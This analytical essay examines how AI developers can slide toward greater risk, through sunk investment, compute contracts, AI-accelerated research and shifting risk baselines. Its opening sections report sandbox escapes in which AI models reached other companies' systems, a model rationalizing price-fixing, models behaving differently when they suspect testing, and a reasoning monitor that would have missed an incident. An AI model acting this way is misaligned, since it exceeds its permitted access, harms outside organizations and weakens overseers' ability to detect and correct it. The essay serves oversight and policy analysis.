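In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* recounts that this disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. It found a fourth in August. That month, CNN reported that a Meta model had also broken into another company's systems during testing, and in September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

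In Anthropic's four cases, the company had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in a separate incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported, testers had given a Claude model internet access on purpose.

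Some of this fits Vaughan's account. In its September assessment, Anthropic blamed the incidents on biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and on recklessness in pursuit of a task. The company had already described milder forms of both in the documents it publishes with each model, and had released the models anyway. In one business simulation, for example, a model found excuses for fixing prices after calling the practice unethical. Anthropic now says the incidents were more severe but did not involve a new kind of misalignment, or departure from what a model's developers intend. O-ring erosion was also a familiar problem, so this is limited reassurance.

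But normalization requires people to notice a signal and accept it, and much of the trouble in 2026 was that nobody noticed. The fourth incident took place in January and went undiscovered for about seven months. Anthropic says its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe, partly because it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution. A commentary called *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes another problem that the company had not spotted earlier, an eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

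It is also unclear whether accepting the milder behavior made the incidents more likely. All four of Anthropic's cases occurred in exercises built by the same outside partner, so a faulty setup and more capable models might have been enough to cause them. To show a slippery slope, a critic would need evidence that Anthropic would have trained or tested its later models differently if it had treated the early signs as unacceptable.

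Anthropic at first played down the problem, saying in July that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment. According to a critic's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it also sent Congress a letter blaming the misconfiguration and later walked that letter back. Amodei has agreed that the company could have handled this better. By September, Anthropic had withdrawn the July explanation, conceding that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. After finding the fourth incident, it had also widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. An organization that had come to see such behavior as normal would have been unlikely to search so widely.

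The company also added monitors that can block a model's actions as they happen, isolated its test environments more strictly, and set requirements for partners that test models without safeguards. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety. OpenAI later paused some training.

Newer models behaved better in these tests. When Anthropic recreated the worst incident in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In a different test, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside its sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent, Help Net Security reported in November.

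These results are hard to interpret because the models may behave differently when they suspect a test. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Judging each model by the last is also risky. A rate of 30 percent looks good next to 80 percent, but few people would have accepted it if they had seen it first. Anthropic called the rate concerning. If it also stated in advance what rate would be low enough, a later model could not pass just by doing somewhat better than a bad predecessor.

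### Judgment by people who did not accept the earlier departures

Vaughan told Times Higher Education that behavior outsiders see as "objectively deviant" can become normal to people inside an organization. This suggests that someone who had no part in accepting earlier departures from a rule should judge the latest one. That person can compare it with the original rule and has no past approvals to defend.

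In Anthropic's investigation, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system. Anthropic also tested a monitoring program that reads a model's reasoning. The program would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Software differs from a committee of engineers, but a human reviewer who starts with the insiders' explanation may also end up sharing their mistake.

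METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has tried to provide this kind of outside judgment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models is low. One of its supporting claims is that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. The report also relies on experiments and direct tests, but this claim resembles NASA's reasoning from shuttles that had returned safely. This claim deserves scrutiny from someone who did not approve the earlier models.

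In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

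The difference in reasons matters more than the agreement about risk. Good safeguards that keep the current models safe may also work for a stronger one, but if the current models are safe because they are weak, their clean record is little evidence that the next model will be safe. An insider who remembers only that the last risk rating was "low" could easily miss this difference.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. It made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change. Anthropic has since begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

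Secrecy remains a problem even with more access. In its second review, published in November, METR again agreed that risk had been low but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how fast AI was speeding up the company's research, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted, but readers cannot weigh it themselves.

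Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and close social ties to the people it evaluates. METR discloses that some of its staff have such ties and that it works from a research center that also hosts employees of AI companies. For catching normalization, the social ties may be a more serious weakness than the lack of authority. A reviewer without authority can still point out that a practice has drifted from the rule, but one who shares the insiders' sense of what is normal may not notice the drift. Cotra notes that there are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Without an agreed standard, it is hard to say how far a company has drifted.

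Evaluators who work inside a company for years may also get used to its habits. Financial auditors face the same danger, and American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step aside after five years. AI evaluators could rotate too, and each new team could read the original rule and the raw test results before hearing why the company thinks the latest exception is acceptable.

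## Sunk investment and cheaper next steps

A company may also keep going because of what it has already invested. An AI developer that has bought computers, signed contracts for more and reorganized its research around AI tools will find it harder to stop than one that is just starting. People often call this a sunk cost problem, but the phrase covers four different things:

- The sunk cost fallacy is the error of continuing because of money or effort that nobody can get back.
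- Contracts and debts change what a company will have to pay in the future if it stops.
- Increasing returns make each further step cheaper or more useful than the one before.
- People who benefit from the investment may gain the power to defend it.

Only the fallacy is irrational, but all four can create a slippery slope. Suppose a company has spent $900 million on a data center, needs another $100 million to finish it, and now expects the finished building to be worth only $80 million. It should stop, because finishing would lose another $20 million. But if stopping meant paying the builder a $50 million penalty, the company would lose less by finishing. A critic who points out the fallacy might change the company's mind in the first case. In the second, finishing is rational, so a critic would have needed to object before the company signed the contract.

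### Experiments on the sunk cost fallacy

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked people to imagine that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy the $50 trip more. Of 61 people, 33 chose the $100 trip. In another question, people imagined running an aircraft company whose rival had just launched a better plane. 85 percent would spend the last $1 million of a $10 million budget on the company's own version if it had already spent the other $9 million, but only 17 percent would put $1 million into the plane if it had spent nothing on it so far.

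Arkes and Blumer also ran a field experiment in which they randomly assigned buyers of theater season tickets to pay either the full price of $15 or a discounted price. In the first half of the season, people who paid full price went to an average of 4.1 of the five plays, compared with 3.3 for those who got a discount. In the second half, attendance no longer differed significantly between the groups.

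*Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) tested whether responsibility for an initial investment affects how much people invest later. Business students played executives who gave $10 million in research money to one of two divisions, saw how it performed, and then divided another $20 million between the two. Students whose chosen division had done badly gave it $13.1 million on average, while those whose chosen division had done well gave it $9.2 million. When somebody else had made the first choice, a failing division received $9.4 million. The students seem to have been trying to justify their own decision more than to recover the money already spent.

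Later work supports a smaller effect. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) repeated a simple sunk cost question with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. People were somewhat more willing to sit through a football game in freezing weather if they imagined having paid for the ticket than if they imagined getting it for free. The difference was fairly small, about 0.3 standard deviations. *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?* (Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro, 2010) describes an experiment in which households in Zambia bought a water disinfectant, some at a surprise discount. The experiment found no evidence that paying more made people use it more.

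Closeness to completion may also help explain the aircraft result. Conlon and Garland (1993) varied it separately from the money spent, and found that closeness to completion, rather than the money spent, made people continue. An AI developer near the end of a training run may be inclined to continue for the same reason, however much the run has cost.

When a model's test results are worse than its developer hoped, the money spent training it is gone whether or not the developer releases it. The experiments suggest that executives will find this hard to accept, especially those who approved the training run. But the effect does not make release inevitable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic's pause on general releases, due to last until its misuse classifiers improve, has already delayed some launches. Staw's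 result is another reason to let someone who did not approve the earlier decision make the next one.

### Contracts for future computing

Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a November 2026 securities filing. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Fortune's account of the filing, puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal more than 13 years of revenue. If revenue kept growing by 47 percent a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would take in that much within eight quarters.

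Most of the money Anthropic has committed is still unspent, so these commitments are not sunk costs. But they make it harder for Anthropic to let its revenue stall for a year while it works on safeguards, as a company with few obligations could. Anthropic has promised to pay for a much larger business, so it needs its revenue to grow. The total may include commitments that Anthropic could cancel, postpone or resell, so it is an upper limit on the pressure.

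The cost of a pause also depends on what the company pauses. Suppose a developer pays $1 billion a week for computing and uses 40 percent of it to train new models. If it stops training for six weeks and leaves those computers idle, it wastes $2.4 billion. But it can use the same computers to serve customers or do safety research, which might recover most of the value. Long computing contracts therefore do more to discourage a company from shrinking than from delaying one model. But a long delay might also shrink the company if customers would leave for a rival with a newer model.

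A company that signs only short-term computing contracts can cut back sooner, but it pays more for the computing it uses, and investors may see the extra expense as waste. Anthropic blamed its operating loss of $567 million that quarter mainly on expensive contracts of this kind.

A wealthy parent company can reduce the pressure. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Alphabet's large advertising business could cover the costs if AI revenue fell short, while Anthropic has no comparable second business.

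### How a first step can make the next one cheaper

Volokh's cost-lowering slope works even if nobody feels committed to anything. His main example, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June*, is a proposal to put video cameras on street lamps. In step A, police record the street but soon erase the tapes. In outcome B, they keep the tapes permanently and add face recognition. Once a city has bought and wired thousands of cameras, moving from A to B costs almost nothing.

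Volokh divides the public into three groups by what they would want if cost didn't matter. He assumes that 30 percent of those who like some kind of camera would still vote against buying any, because of the expense.

| Group | Share of public | Yes to A, before any cameras | Yes to B, before any cameras | Yes to B, once A is in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants no cameras | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
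| Wants A only | 20% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Wants B | 60% | 42% | 42% | 60% |
| Total | 100% | 56% | 42% | 60% |

If someone proposes B at the start, it loses to having no cameras, by 58 percent to 42. But if someone proposes A first, it wins with 56 percent, and B then wins with 60 percent. The result for B changes because of the 18 percent who like face recognition but think cameras cost too much. At the start, they prefer no cameras, then B, and lastly A, which would cost just as much as B and do less. Like some voters in the welfare example, they prefer both extremes to the middle, which economists call multi-peaked preferences. Once the cameras are paid for, they no longer object to B, although their opinion of face recognition has not changed.

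If the 14 percent who voted for A but did not want B had foreseen the second vote and opposed A, it would have received only 42 percent and failed. Volokh suggests two ways for these voters to get A without B following. A constitutional rule could forbid B, or the city could make B expensive by buying cameras that do not work with face recognition.

Something similar could happen inside an AI company. In step A, the company lets its models write and debug research code while people choose the experiments. In outcome B, the models choose and run the experiments with little oversight. At first, some staff oppose B in principle, and others oppose it only because setting it up would take months and the models would make too many mistakes. During step A, the company builds the software that connects models to its computers, staff learn to instruct the models, and a better model arrives, so the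 practical objections no longer apply. The staff who object in principle may then be outnumbered, even though nobody has persuaded them otherwise.

As in Volokh's camera example, a company could deliberately make B harder. It might give its research models no way to start a large training run, so that handing over this decision would require new engineering and a new approval. This would work only as long as the company resisted removing the barrier, which the models could help it do easily.

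### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

METR's assessment of November 5, 2026 provides evidence that this kind of cost is falling. A small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

That estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's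 earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another is that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

For a slippery slope, the cause of the acceleration matters more than the exact speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's findings on the cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check that share because of the redactions.

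*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' output. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If algorithms normally supply 60 percent of progress and the contribution from computing stays the same, algorithms must improve about 2.7 times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computers for experiments. In a simple model that weights them equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labor, so researchers would have to get about seven times as much done.

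Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra guesses, with a wide margin of error, that keeping up the doubled pace now takes about ten times the labor. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12 times. If better models keep raising this gain faster than good ideas become scarce, each step will make the next one easier. If ideas become scarce faster, progress will slow by itself.

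A company could speed up its research and still supervise its models well, so faster research is not yet outcome B. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. But researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life", which suggested such contributions could come soon.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported that AI had not significantly accelerated its research as a whole. This was one of the main findings of *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety report on the model of that name. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. According to figures from the report cited by The News International, AI wrote more than 75 percent of the lab's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

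These two facts are compatible. If writing code takes up 30 percent of a project's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the project still takes 70 percent as long as before, so it is only about 1.4 times as fast. The gain is smaller when people also have to guide the AI and correct its code.

In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a more dramatic account. According to *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026), he told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent progress. Google had launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and mid-November, so the situation may have changed after the report. But Kavukcuoglu did not give a measured rate, and AI could be a major factor in the lab's progress without speeding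 it up.

Each statement was also convenient. A finding of no acceleration keeps a company below a threshold that would require more safeguards, while a leader who praises self-improvement may impress investors and recruits. The October report is better evidence because it describes an assessment, though the company was assessing itself. Together with METR's findings, it suggests that handing code to AI can make the next step easier, but not always by much.

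### Who gains the power to defend the investment

In Volokh's political power slope, step A strengthens the people who want B or weakens those who oppose it. Unlike a cost-lowering slope, it can lead to B even if A doesn't make B cheaper.

AI investment creates many potential defenders, including chip makers, cloud companies, shareholders (including employees), and businesses that have built products on a model. Some of them already spend money on politics. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

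People's financial interests do not reliably predict what they will say. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed. His position fits his financial interests, since a slowdown might leave Nvidia's hardware unsold, but the leaders who agreed also run companies with a great deal to lose.

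Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced that it would delay training its next generation of models. One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors will accept a delay, since they may have liked something else in the announcement or expected the law to slow rivals too. But it does count against the idea that a listed company's shares must fall when it announces a delay.

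A company can also use this mechanism to support restraint. Anthropic recently moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. If they stay there, people who argue for moving faster will face more colleagues whose work depends on taking care.

### What a pause costs before and after

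Each of these investments changes what a developer gives up by pausing.

| Investment | Cost of pausing before it | Extra cost of pausing after it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | The model's future benefits | None, though the money already spent can feel wasted |
| Long computing contracts | Delayed growth | Payments for computers the company cannot put to good use |
| AI tools that double the pace of research | One week of progress for each week of delay | A second week of progress, measured at the old pace |
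| A large group of customers and investors | Few people object | Lost customers and organized opposition |

Contracts and faster research are therefore the strongest candidates for a slope, because both make turning back harder over time. When research moves twice as fast, a six-week pause gives up what would once have been twelve weeks of progress. The faster pace may be a good reason to pause, since the models are also changing faster than people can study them, but it makes it harder to persuade colleagues to do so.

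It is less clear whether B would have come anyway. METR found that computing growth does not explain the acceleration, which counts against the simplest trend, in which companies buy more hardware and progress follows. But several companies use similar AI tools, so if one refused them, the others would probably still automate much of their research. The contracts also partly reflect demand for AI that existed before anyone signed them.

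Executives do not cite past investment as a reason to keep developing AI. Amodei calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He does not mention contracts, but an executive who felt pressure from them would have little reason to say so.

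Some companies have also taken step A without reaching B. Google DeepMind handed most of its coding to AI but reported that people still guided most changes. Despite its enormous commitments, Anthropic delayed the start of its next round of pretraining (the main phase of training) from November to January, although no safety incident forced it to. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress. These cases show that investment does not make B certain, though neither company has yet shown that it would accept a delay of many months.

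The first step is harder to refuse because people seldom know in advance which investments will trap them. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the harm is obvious, the technology is so much a part of daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the car, whose early critics worried most about the dust it raised from unpaved roads.

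The dilemma affects both sides of the argument about small steps. Gradual deployment helps people learn about a technology, but using it also makes it hard to change. Critics who refuse the first step avoid that problem but have to decide when the evidence is weakest. Collingridge recommended choosing options whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. For an AI company, this could mean keeping older research methods usable or writing contracts that let it postpone deliveries without a penalty.

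### A forced wait between steps

Requiring a delay can also keep the next step from becoming automatic. In November 2026, Amodei proposed a federal law that would include a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but it can still use it for safety and security work. The company calls this an experiment and says the wait may get longer.

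Such a rule acts directly on the cost-lowering slope by temporarily withholding the tool that makes the next step cheap. It also gives people time to find faults in a model before its work becomes part of its successor.

The wait delays research by less than its full length because researchers can still use older models. Suppose a new generation requires 240 days of research at the old human pace. The newest model doubles that pace, and the previous model increases it by half. Without a wait, the work takes 120 days. A 14-day wait adds 3.5 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days adds 15 to 22.5 days. If the previous model gave no help, the same 60 to 90 days would add 30 to 45 days. The rule therefore delays research most when a new model is a large improvement on the last, which is also when people most need time to examine it.

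An obvious objection is that a company that waits alone could lose its lead. Amodei wrote that six weeks is "very substantial in a race" where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which helps to explain why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself and suggested 60 to 90 for everyone. A federal law would solve this problem among American companies but would not bind Chinese ones, which Amodei estimates are only six to twelve months behind. If the wait added about three weeks to each generation and an American company produced three generations a year, it would lose about two months of that lead each year, unless Chinese developers also slowed down.

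Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping rules to benefit itself. The plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would not burden small startups. But the same speed limit for all of the leading companies could help whoever is ahead stay ahead. That would be a reason for an independent agency to set the length of the wait, as long as it did not depend on the companies for its expertise.

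The rule would also be hard to enforce. Regulators would need to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable, and a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in smaller steps. Safety research also overlaps with other research. For example, a model that fixes bugs in a monitoring system may improve software that the company also uses for training. An outside inspector would see little of this, so Amodei's plan includes evaluators who work inside companies.

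Some objections are that the wait may be too short. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, which would fit within 90 days but not within 60, or within Anthropic's 14 days. A company could also recover much of the lost time by collecting ideas during the wait and having the new model test them as soon as the wait ended. Once the wait is over, the company may continue regardless of the test results. To prevent this, Amodei's plan would also let the government or licensed testers block a training run. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports a separate attempt to put "speed limits" on AI into California law. Any such law would work better if it required the company to show that it had fixed the problems found during the wait before the wait could end.

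## Risk measured against a shifting baseline

A waiting period gives people time to examine a new model, but their verdict also depends on what they compare it with. Absolute risk is the total risk of some harm, while marginal risk is the part that one model adds to a chosen starting point, called the baseline. If the baseline includes the models already in use, each release (step A) becomes part of the baseline for the next. Total risk could then reach a level that people would have refused at the outset (outcome B), even though every model passed its test.

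### Four baselines for one model

A developer can compare a new model with a world without modern AI, the tools available in some fixed year, its own previous model, or a competitor's model. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic biological attack is 0.21 percent a year once the new model is available. The table uses invented figures to show how much the choice of baseline matters.

| Baseline | Yearly risk at the baseline | Risk the new model adds | Relative increase |
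|---|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 0.10% | 0.11 points | 110% |
| AI tools of 2023 | 0.12% | 0.09 points | 75% |
| Developer's previous model | 0.19% | 0.02 points | 11% |
| Best competing model | 0.20% | 0.01 points | 5% |

Every row describes the same model and the same danger, but depending on the baseline, the developer could truthfully report that risk has more than doubled or that it has risen by 5%.

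Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms, as in the third column. A 5 percent rise in heart attack deaths would mean hundreds of thousands more deaths a year worldwide, while the same rise in shark attack deaths would mean less than one. They also want developers to define the baseline, since it is often unclear whether it includes a developer's own current systems or only its competitors'.

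For cyberattacks, researchers can use past incidents and expert judgment to estimate what the risk would be without language models, then estimate how much the models add, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does. Other risks, such as losing control of an AI system, have no earlier baseline because they can't exist without AI, so AI accounts for all of that risk.

### Why marginal risk is often the right measure

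Measuring marginal risk makes sense for the same reason the counterfactual test does. If a library book already gives a criminal the same help, withholding a model protects nobody. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to open-weight models, which anyone can download. A model that only reproduces capabilities that are already inexpensive and accessible adds little risk. However, most evaluations do not systematically compare models with what was already available.

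Marginal risk is also easier to measure, because catastrophes are too rare to provide good statistics on absolute risk. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar difficulty for organizations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. These organizations often cannot find out how many of the old process's decisions were correct, but they can still compare it with the AI system.

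The case is different when a new system replaces an old one, as when a railway installs new signals and removes the old ones. European transport regulation includes a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Successive approvals should therefore not raise the risk. AI developers' comparisons are looser, because they may tolerate a small increase in risk and because a new model usually joins older and competing models instead of replacing them.

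### Twenty small increases

Suppose a company may release a model if it adds no more than 5 percent to the risk left by the one before. If each model uses the full allowance, twenty releases multiply the risk by:

1.05<sup>20</sup> ≈ 2.65

All twenty models passed. Suppose instead that total risk may never exceed its original level by more than 20 percent. Three releases raise it to 1.16 times the original. A fourth would raise it to 1.22, so the company must improve its safeguards or stop.

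The second rule works because the company can use up its allowance. If the company reset the baseline every year, after every three releases, it could release fifteen models in five years, each raising the risk by 5%, and about double the total risk (1.05<sup>15</sup> ≈ 2.08).

A limit on the risk each release can add also encourages companies to take smaller steps. A model that raises risk by 9 percent would exceed a 5 percent limit, but the company can reach the same level with two models that each raise it by about 4.4 percent. The machine learning researcher David Krueger, who thinks the concept of marginal risk helps developers justify unacceptable dangers, points out that they can shrink the risk of every step this way without slowing down. A limit on the increase per year would prevent this, but Krueger had not seen anybody propose one.

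Small differences are also harder to detect. Detecting a difference a quarter as large takes roughly sixteen times as many participants. A trial just large enough to detect a 20 percent improvement in what novices can do would usually miss a 5 percent one. The company could then report many times in a row that its new model showed no significant difference from the last one.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) suggest that if the range of uncertainty around a result overlaps the intolerable level, evaluators should collect more data before concluding that the model is below it. They also warn against judging the risk of each open-weight release against the previous one, which they call "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". A developer who made a mistake could not take back the published weights.

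The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also recognizes the problem. Its *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* uses the term "risk creep" for the way small increases in risk from many models can compound.

### Several developers with an allowance each

When several companies each have an allowance, total risk rises faster. In Krueger's example, ten companies each raise the risk by 1 percent a month. Together they raise it by about 10 percent a month, which would more than triple it in a year.

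Krueger also roughly estimated each company's share of the total risk. He reasoned that with three to ten leading developers, each company's marginal risk should still be a tenth to a third of the total. If the total is a serious chance of human extinction, even a tenth of it is far too much.

A commenter replied that the risks overlap. Suppose three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first to build one has a 90 percent chance of failing to make it safe. The chance of catastrophe is 72 percent with one developer, 86.4 percent with two and 89.3 percent with three, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points rather than a third of the total. Krueger agreed that his estimate had been too simple. He added that developers use similar technology, so their systems may fail for the same reasons, which makes the risks overlap even more.

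The correction's arithmetic is right, but it makes marginal risk look worse as a test of what is acceptable. In the commenter's example, each new company adds less risk as the world becomes more dangerous, so the test gets easier to pass when people most need it to be strict. Yet the whole 89 percent would disappear if all three companies withdrew together.

Overlap matters much less when the risks are small and independent. Krueger imagines a virus laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1 percent chance of starting a pandemic each month, or 11.4 percent over a year. With a second, equally insecure laboratory, the chance that at least one of them starts a pandemic within the year is 21.4 percent. The second laboratory adds nearly as much risk as the first, and few people would accept the first one's existence as an excuse for it.

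### When a competitor's model is the baseline

Thirteen organizations had published frameworks by October 2025, according to the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). At least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

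Some of these baselines are vague. Amazon asks whether a model gives "material" help beyond other public research and tools, which might include other models. Meta's test is more demanding because it places a model in the critical category only if a particular threat scenario would not occur without it. If two companies release equally dangerous models, perhaps neither would count as critical, because an attacker could have used the other.

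Courts have dealt with a similar puzzle. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his disease. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without the exposure at that mine, yet some legal systems would hold all five owners liable.

The argument for measuring risk against competitors' models is that expensive safeguards may achieve little if an equally capable model is available without them. A company relying on this argument has to show that the competitor's model has crossed a threshold, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. It is difficult to establish whether even a company's own model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards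 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model had definitely crossed the relevant one.

Even with perfect information, lowering safeguards leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues list three:

- Awareness: bad actors know about the competitor's unguarded model.
- Low switching costs: they can move to that model easily.
- No complementarities: using two unguarded models together gives them no extra advantage.

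They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold. A would-be attacker may know only the most famous chatbots, or may lack the skill to run a downloaded model. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either alone.

The number of accidents depends on how many people use a model. Suppose that, without safeguards, one in a million users comes to serious harm by following bad health advice. If a company with 10 million users drops its safeguards, about 10 people come to harm. If a rival with 100 million different users then does the same, the total rises to about 110. If two models each carry a 1 percent risk of loss of control, the danger could be nearly double that of one model alone, and the models might also interact in ways that make it worse.

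Williams and colleagues expect standards to erode either suddenly or gradually. In a sudden collapse, one reckless company lowers its safeguards and the others follow to avoid losing customers. In a gradual decline, many companies make small reductions that each look reasonable, and nobody adds them up. A regulator who watched total risk could interrupt either process. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths.

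### How the companies' clauses have changed

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of another developer only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The reason was that the risk Anthropic added would then be "small". If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US government to act.

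The rewrite that removed the general promise to pause also changed how this comparison works. Under version 3.4, Anthropic estimates the absolute risk from each threat and promises to say when a model's absolute risk is significant, even if its marginal contribution is limited. If the company judges industry-wide risk to be high and uses marginal risk to help justify going ahead, it must describe what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

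Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve these risk assessments. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them too.

This arrangement makes the argument from competitors more visible and harder to use, but it does not limit the total risk the argument can justify. Anthropic also decides whether industry-wide risk is high and whether the comparison played a major role. It defines a marginal risk analysis as one that accounts for the risks other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. One company alone may be unable to avoid those risks, but the companies together, or a government, could reduce them.

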